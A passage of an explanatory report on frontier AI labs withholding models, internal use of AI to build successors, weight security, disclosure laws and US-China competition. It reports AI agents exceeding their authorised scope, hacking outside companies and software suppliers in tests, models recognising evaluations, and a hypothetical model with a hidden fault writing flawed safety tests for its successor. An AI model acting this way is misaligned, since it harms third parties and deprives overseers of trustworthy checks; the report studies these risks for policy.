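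He also expected outside critics to improve safety more than performance. Developers can easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe, but less easily about what it can do, because they get quick feedback when it fails at a task. This supports Kokotajlo's proposal to invite outsiders to look for faults without giving them the code.

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He suggested that a project could be open while advanced AI was far off and become secretive later, though he noted that nobody could then rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits. The makers of closed frontier models have since done roughly this, and now publish much less about how they train their models.

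Secrecy has not given companies the spare time that Bostrom hoped a leader would have. By Epoch AI's count, the median lead lasts about seven weeks, much too short for the six months of safety work he had in mind. Publishing everything could still make matters worse, because detailed papers on training methods would help to close the gap between American and Chinese models. Amodei puts the usual gap at six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*.

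Bostrom also predicted that openness about capabilities would help governments see when to take control. In 2026 White House officials considered requiring approval for new models after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. Companies that want to avoid such attention have a reason to reveal less, so governments that penalise companies for disclosure may learn less about the next model.

### Four models held back in 2026

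Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it to about 50 organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

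| Model | Who had access | Who decided | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations at first | Anthropic | That it was exceptionally good at finding software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | A small group of testers | OpenAI | That OpenAI put them in its highest risk category |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, for internal tests | OpenAI | That it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
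| Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group at first | Google | That it was Google's new frontier model |

The company made the decision in every case. The main danger with Mythos and the cyber functions was misuse by customers, so withholding them from most customers was sensible. GPT-6.1 Astra posed a different problem, because a model that exceeds its authority can do damage even when only its developer is using it. Cancelling the release protected customers but did not by itself protect OpenAI's own systems or anyone those systems could reach.

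The public knows about these four models because the companies announced them or the press found out. They may not be typical of the models companies hold back, since any model still secret would be missing from a table like this.

### When a model helps to build the next one

A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2023 engineers were copying short pieces of code from a chatbot, and that by 2026 AI agents were writing and editing whole files. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. It accepts that if AI systems could fully build their successors, how people secure and monitor them would matter much more.

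A model that works on its successor can do harm that a model answering customers' questions usually can't. It may have access to the training software, the company's chips and perhaps the model weights. If it has a hidden fault, it might write flawed safety tests or produce training data that passes the fault on. Engineers would then use the new model to help build a third, and the original fault would become harder to trace. No customer would be using any of these models, so nobody outside the company would notice the fault.

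The same delay before release also matters more when research is faster. Suppose a company always releases its models six months after it starts using them. If each new model takes six months to build, the public is one generation behind. If AI cuts the build time to two months, the public is three generations behind.

Anthropic has begun to delay internal use of new models as well as their release. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argues that even the company's 14-day wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. The company may lengthen the wait. Two weeks is long enough to run many standard tests, but METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would allow for a study closer to that length.

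Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei calls the delays costly in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both measures are needed because if a company stopped releasing models but kept using them to speed up its research, the public would be safer from misuse but would know less and less about how far along the company really was. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current products stay on sale in the meantime.

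### What researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and most of the others were academics.

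Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on factors such as the company or government action. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves. That is a broader claim, since a company can reserve its best system while selling a weaker one. "Internal" meant withheld from the public, but not necessarily from the government.

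The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. The shortage of compute came up in 10 interviews. Chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, and one former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The danger of capabilities spreading came up in six interviews. One participant expected companies to keep their largest models and sell smaller ones trained to imitate them, partly because competitors can use a released model's answers to train their own.

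Money was also the main reason for expecting a release. In ten interviews, participants said companies needed revenue or had to satisfy investors. A start-up founder argued that a company that has to raise another $20 billion every year can't hide its best product for long. In seven interviews, participants raised the idea that the government would step in, and one researcher at a frontier company thought the FBI would raid any company that tried to keep such a model to itself.

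The sample is small and not random, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the percentages. So far both groups look partly right, because in 2026 companies sold some models that speed up AI research while withholding others. Nearly all the participants favoured some form of transparency, though they disagreed about whether governments should set fixed limits on AI research.

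### Keeping the weights from thieves

Withholding a model doesn't stop anyone from stealing it. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security staff at leading companies have told him that China has probably penetrated their systems and could take what it really wanted. He adds that stronger security would slow the companies down. His account is second-hand, but Harris and Harris heard much the same from their own sources.

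Because model weights are large files, a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the building. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy them, which gives guards time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They are much less useful for protecting methods, because an employee can remember an important idea and explain it to a new employer.

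Anthropic has set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research onto similar ones to protect its methods. Mathur reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and is replacing some outside software with its own. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI is finding across the industry.

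*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere. It concludes that companies face threats from foreign states that no company can deal with alone. The specialists gave the highest priority to a government policy for deterring theft and sabotage. They also favoured tamper-resistant modules to hold model weights, and special hardware to protect the weights while a model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer helps. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations.

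Companies can take most of these measures and still be open about what their models can do. Publishing a model's test scores doesn't make its weights easier to steal, though high scores may attract more thieves.

### What the law makes companies reveal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. For models they have not released, the main duties are:

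- The company publishes a general framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months.
- It reports a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tells the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

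Until a company releases a model, the public sees only the framework. The company must publish a report on the model when it releases it, but it can use the model internally for months beforehand without announcing that it exists. The summaries are about risk, so they needn't include a full account of what the model can do.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. The theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign state without having to report it under this rule. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers might not count either if nobody was hurt. KTVU reports that Gemini hacked three companies in May and that Google revealed this in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

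California also has a new protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who found a problem by chance might have to rely on older, more general laws. This matters if Kokotajlo is right that only a few dozen people will know enough to object.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it largely follows the California law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

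The European Union's AI Act can apply to a model earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations. It must also assess serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only for research, although the argument would be weaker if that research produced the next model it sold in Europe.

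Amodei's proposed law would deal with part of this gap because it covers internal use, but the public would still depend on the regulator to pass on what it learned.

### Between secrecy and release

Trusted access, the method Anthropic used for Mythos, lets defenders benefit early while keeping a model from most attackers. But each new organisation adds people who might leak their access. Bloomberg reported in April that a few members of an online group had used Mythos Preview without permission, through one of Anthropic's contractors. Choosing the trusted users also raises the same worry about favouritism as the government's June order.

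Confidential government testing avoids some of this. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Customers could not have found this with the filters on. However, the institute published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Governments also have their own reasons for secrecy, since an intelligence agency that finds a model useful for hacking may not want others to know how capable it is.

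Independent evaluators working inside a company can examine models it hasn't released to customers, as METR did, but the company decides whether to invite them and what to redact. Outside testers can also make mistakes. When one of Meta's models hacked another company, Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular had let the model reach the internet.

Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 researchers would require less trust in any one evaluator, but it would be harder to secure. Even if none of them could copy the weights, some might collect the model's answers to train a rival model. A company could reduce this risk by limiting each person's use and watching for suspicious patterns, though it might then be tempted to flag a persistent critic's use as suspicious.

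A more modest rule would give evaluators a legal right of entry and make the company publish test scores within, say, 30 days of starting to use a model internally. The company could keep its weights and methods secret. The scores would be less reliable for models that recognise tests, so evaluators would also need to see how staff used the model in real work. Rivals would learn from the scores how far ahead the company was. That could make a close race more dangerous, as in the 2013 race model, or help companies slow down together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

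## China's laboratories, published models and state chip programme

Several Chinese AI companies let anyone download their models, while American competitors keep some of theirs private. This weakens the claim that the United States needs a Manhattan Project because China is running one. China does have a secret state programme that people involved compare to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to build chipmaking machines.

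### Competing companies and a strong state

China's leading AI developers are very different companies making similar products. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Alibaba sells goods online and rents out computing power. Moonshot AI and Zhipu are Beijing start-ups; Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Xiaomi makes phones and cars. These companies compete for engineers, chips and customers, and in May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%.

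The central government sets goals and pays for part of the work. In 2017 it published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2025 it set targets for using AI in factories, hospitals and offices under a policy called AI Plus. A national fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) invests in AI companies. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must register it with the internet regulator, which checks its political content.

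Chinese cities also compete to support AI companies. In March 2025 state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Zhipu, and several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. This competition spreads public money over many projects, some of them wasteful, whereas a national project would concentrate it in one.

Officials do interfere, sometimes with bad results. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but the training kept failing and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's.

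China's armed forces use the companies' models, but it is hard to tell how closely the companies cooperate. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu denied. Journalists have found Chinese military tenders that mention DeepSeek, but an army can use an open-weight model without its maker's cooperation. Chinese military researchers had earlier built a tool on Meta's Llama in this way. However, Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, so a firm that received such a request would find it much harder to refuse than Anthropic did.

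### Why they publish their weights

Alibaba can give away a model and earn money from the computing that customers need to run it. A start-up that publishes a model gets free advertising, and outside programmers find the model's mistakes. Foreign businesses that won't send their data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they would struggle to serve the whole world themselves.

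DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly, and that publishing helps to attract talented people. The government also likes companies to publish their models, because this makes other countries more dependent on Chinese technology.

None of these reasons is permanent. Alibaba has already kept some of its largest models closed, and a company that took the lead would have more to lose by publishing. Beijing could also order the companies to stop publishing their models.

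### The secret programme

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project patterns of light onto silicon. Shorter wavelengths can produce finer circuits. Chinese chipmakers use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nanometres, while the makers of the best AI chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

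A high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers. It keeps its teams apart so that they don't know what the others are doing, and some employees sleep at work during the week.

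China had announced its general aim of making its own chips, but it hid this project's existence, methods and staff. Most of the secrecy rules were like those Groves set for the Manhattan Project. The Shenzhen team, however, is copying a machine that factories already use, whereas Groves's engineers didn't know whether a bomb would work. That makes the project more like the Soviet bomb project, which had the American design and still needed four years to produce the material for a bomb.

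The optics are the hardest part for the Chinese team. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, so the machine needs extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses, which the German company Zeiss takes months to make. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. When Reuters described the prototype, it had produced EUV light but not a working chip. The government wanted chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

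This account depends mostly on two unnamed people, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. But in October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He did not say when it would be ready.

### A year of slow progress

Most of the visible progress since then has been in the older technology. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that Aishengna, a little-known state company, had begun producing advanced DUV machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares this with the 130 a year that ASML makes. The Chinese machine also needs more testing.

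China's chip programme isn't entirely Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the leading domestic DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. An analyst quoted there describes Huawei's role as project management. Prototypes are useless unless a chip factory agrees to try them, and Huawei has the money and influence to get factories to do so. This is probably the best argument for central direction in the Chinese case, but it applies to a supply chain with thousands of firms, not to training a model.

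The main public news on EUV was a light source from a start-up, Langdao Silex, which claims an output of more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that the company displayed the device without switching it on, and seems to measure its power before the mirrors absorb any of the light. One South Korean professor suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless.

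Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* explains that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, so a layer that needs four costs more than it would with EUV. Errors also accumulate. If each exposure spoiled 2% of the chips, ten exposures would leave 82% working and 40 would leave 45%.

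CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography China's most stubborn bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. This bottleneck limits any Chinese AGI project, public or secret. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, about as many as Elon Musk's AI company had at a single site in Memphis. Chinese firms also have Nvidia chips, some smuggled, and rent others abroad. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and that the Chinese government opposed the restriction.

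### Is there a secret AGI project too?

In 2023 Zhu Songchun, a prominent scientist who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, urged the Chinese government to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders to apply a "whole-nation system" to AI, with particular attention to chips and basic software. News reports have described officials discouraging AI researchers from travelling to the United States. All this is consistent with a secret project, but also with a government that only wants a strong industry and fears losing its experts.

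American assessments published so far don't describe a secret national AI project in China. In their 2025 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies wrote that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), which Kyle Chan co-wrote, describes state support for chips, data centres, energy, researchers and uses of AI. Both documents concern open support for a whole industry. The agencies may know things they haven't published.

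A prototype from the chip programme, the size of a factory floor, stayed out of the news for most of a year, so the lack of reports about a secret AGI project is only limited evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such a project exists, and a 50% chance that the public would have heard of it by now if it did. Hearing nothing should lower the first figure to about 5%. It would fall to about 1% only if the chance of public discovery were around 90%.

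Two kinds of indirect evidence are slightly more useful for detecting a secret frontier project. Such a project would need a large share of China's scarce chips, and the companies would notice if those chips disappeared. It would also need many of the best researchers. Flerov inferred the American bomb project because physicists had stopped publishing, but DeepSeek and its rivals still publish detailed papers. A small project, or one using an unusual method, could escape both checks.

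The public evidence suggests that China has no large secret project, but it doesn't rule one out and is little help in predicting next year. China's government might never need to build its own Los Alamos. It could take over DeepSeek or Alibaba's AI division in a week, and foreigners might first notice when the company stopped releasing models. American officials who treat a secret Chinese project as an established fact would be repeating the mistake made about the German bomb, although this time the rival could still decide to start one.

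### How far behind is China?

| Who measured it | Gap | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | Open-weight models with the best models of any kind |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 | Chinese models with American ones |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models with the leading closed ones, on cyber tasks |
| Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% in March 2026 | Users' ratings of the best American and Chinese models |
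| Stanford's AI Index | 23 to 1 in 2025 | Private investment in AI in the United States and China |

Trump said in September that the American lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He didn't say how the lead was measured.

Stanford's 2.7% gap looks tiny partly because of the scale. The best models score around 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points, which means users prefer the stronger model in roughly 56% of direct comparisons. Most people ask chatbots fairly easy questions, which good models all answer well. Cyber tasks can take many steps, and a slightly weaker model may fail at one of them and never finish.

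The investment figures exaggerate the gap between the United States and China. American investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025 and Chinese investors $12.4 billion, but these figures count only private deals. They leave out much of the Chinese state's money and what large companies spend on their own projects. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Investment also buys the chips that will train later models and serve customers, so a country whose best model is nearly as capable as its rival's may still be able to run far fewer copies of it.

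The estimates in months compare only models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than estimated. A company might also train a model on questions like those in the public tests, which would make the gap look narrower.

A constant lag in months could be harmless now but dangerous later if AI progress speeds up. If the time horizon of AI doubles every four months, a country four months behind has half the leader's time horizon. If AI speeds up research until the horizon doubles every month, the same lag would leave that country with one-sixteenth.

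### What published weights change

An American national project would usually aim to protect a lead. Published weights shorten that lead over other countries, because even a country with no frontier developer can download a Chinese model and be only months behind. They also reduce the value of keeping an ability secret. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic said that a Moonshot model could find the same software flaws as the two models Washington had restricted. The project could still guard its newest model's abilities, but only until open models matched them.

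Openness also benefits the leaders. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and use its ideas without publishing anything in return, which might lengthen their lead. Chinese companies learn from closed American models by collecting their answers and training on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If this is an important reason why Chinese companies stay close, they would fall further behind once American companies stopped selling their best models. An American government could then lengthen its lead simply by keeping models internal, with the dangers that Kokotajlo describes.

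Stopping anyone also becomes harder, because there is no single Chinese project for Washington to buy out, bargain with or, under MAIM, sabotage. If Beijing closed DeepSeek, copies of its models would remain on computers all over the world, and people could keep retraining them, including to remove their safeguards. But training the next frontier model still takes a very large number of chips in a few places, so governments could agree to limit new training even though they can't recall old models. Each release they fail to prevent gives everyone else a slightly more dangerous model to start from.

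### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments have begun to talk. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold official discussions on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. At their Washington summit in September they agreed on two things, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' statements:

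- A regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- A channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used "AI". The difference could matter if the talks ever produce a treaty. Washington now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the White House's wording doesn't show that the two sides have begun to discuss limits on AI far beyond human ability.

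Trump and Xi also described the purpose differently. Xi said at the White House the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also ruled out sharing much, and CBS News quotes him as saying: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

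Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In Xinhua's vaguer account, relayed by Global Times, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a Chinese promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

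If Bessent's version is right, the leaders went further than Xi and President Biden did in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But nobody has said which military actions count as major, or how either side would check what the other's weapons do. The agreements don't limit training or provide for inspections, so they do little to build the trust that Katzke and Futerman think could end a race.

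The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But US officials would first have to know what had happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI needed about a week to work out that the agents were its own.
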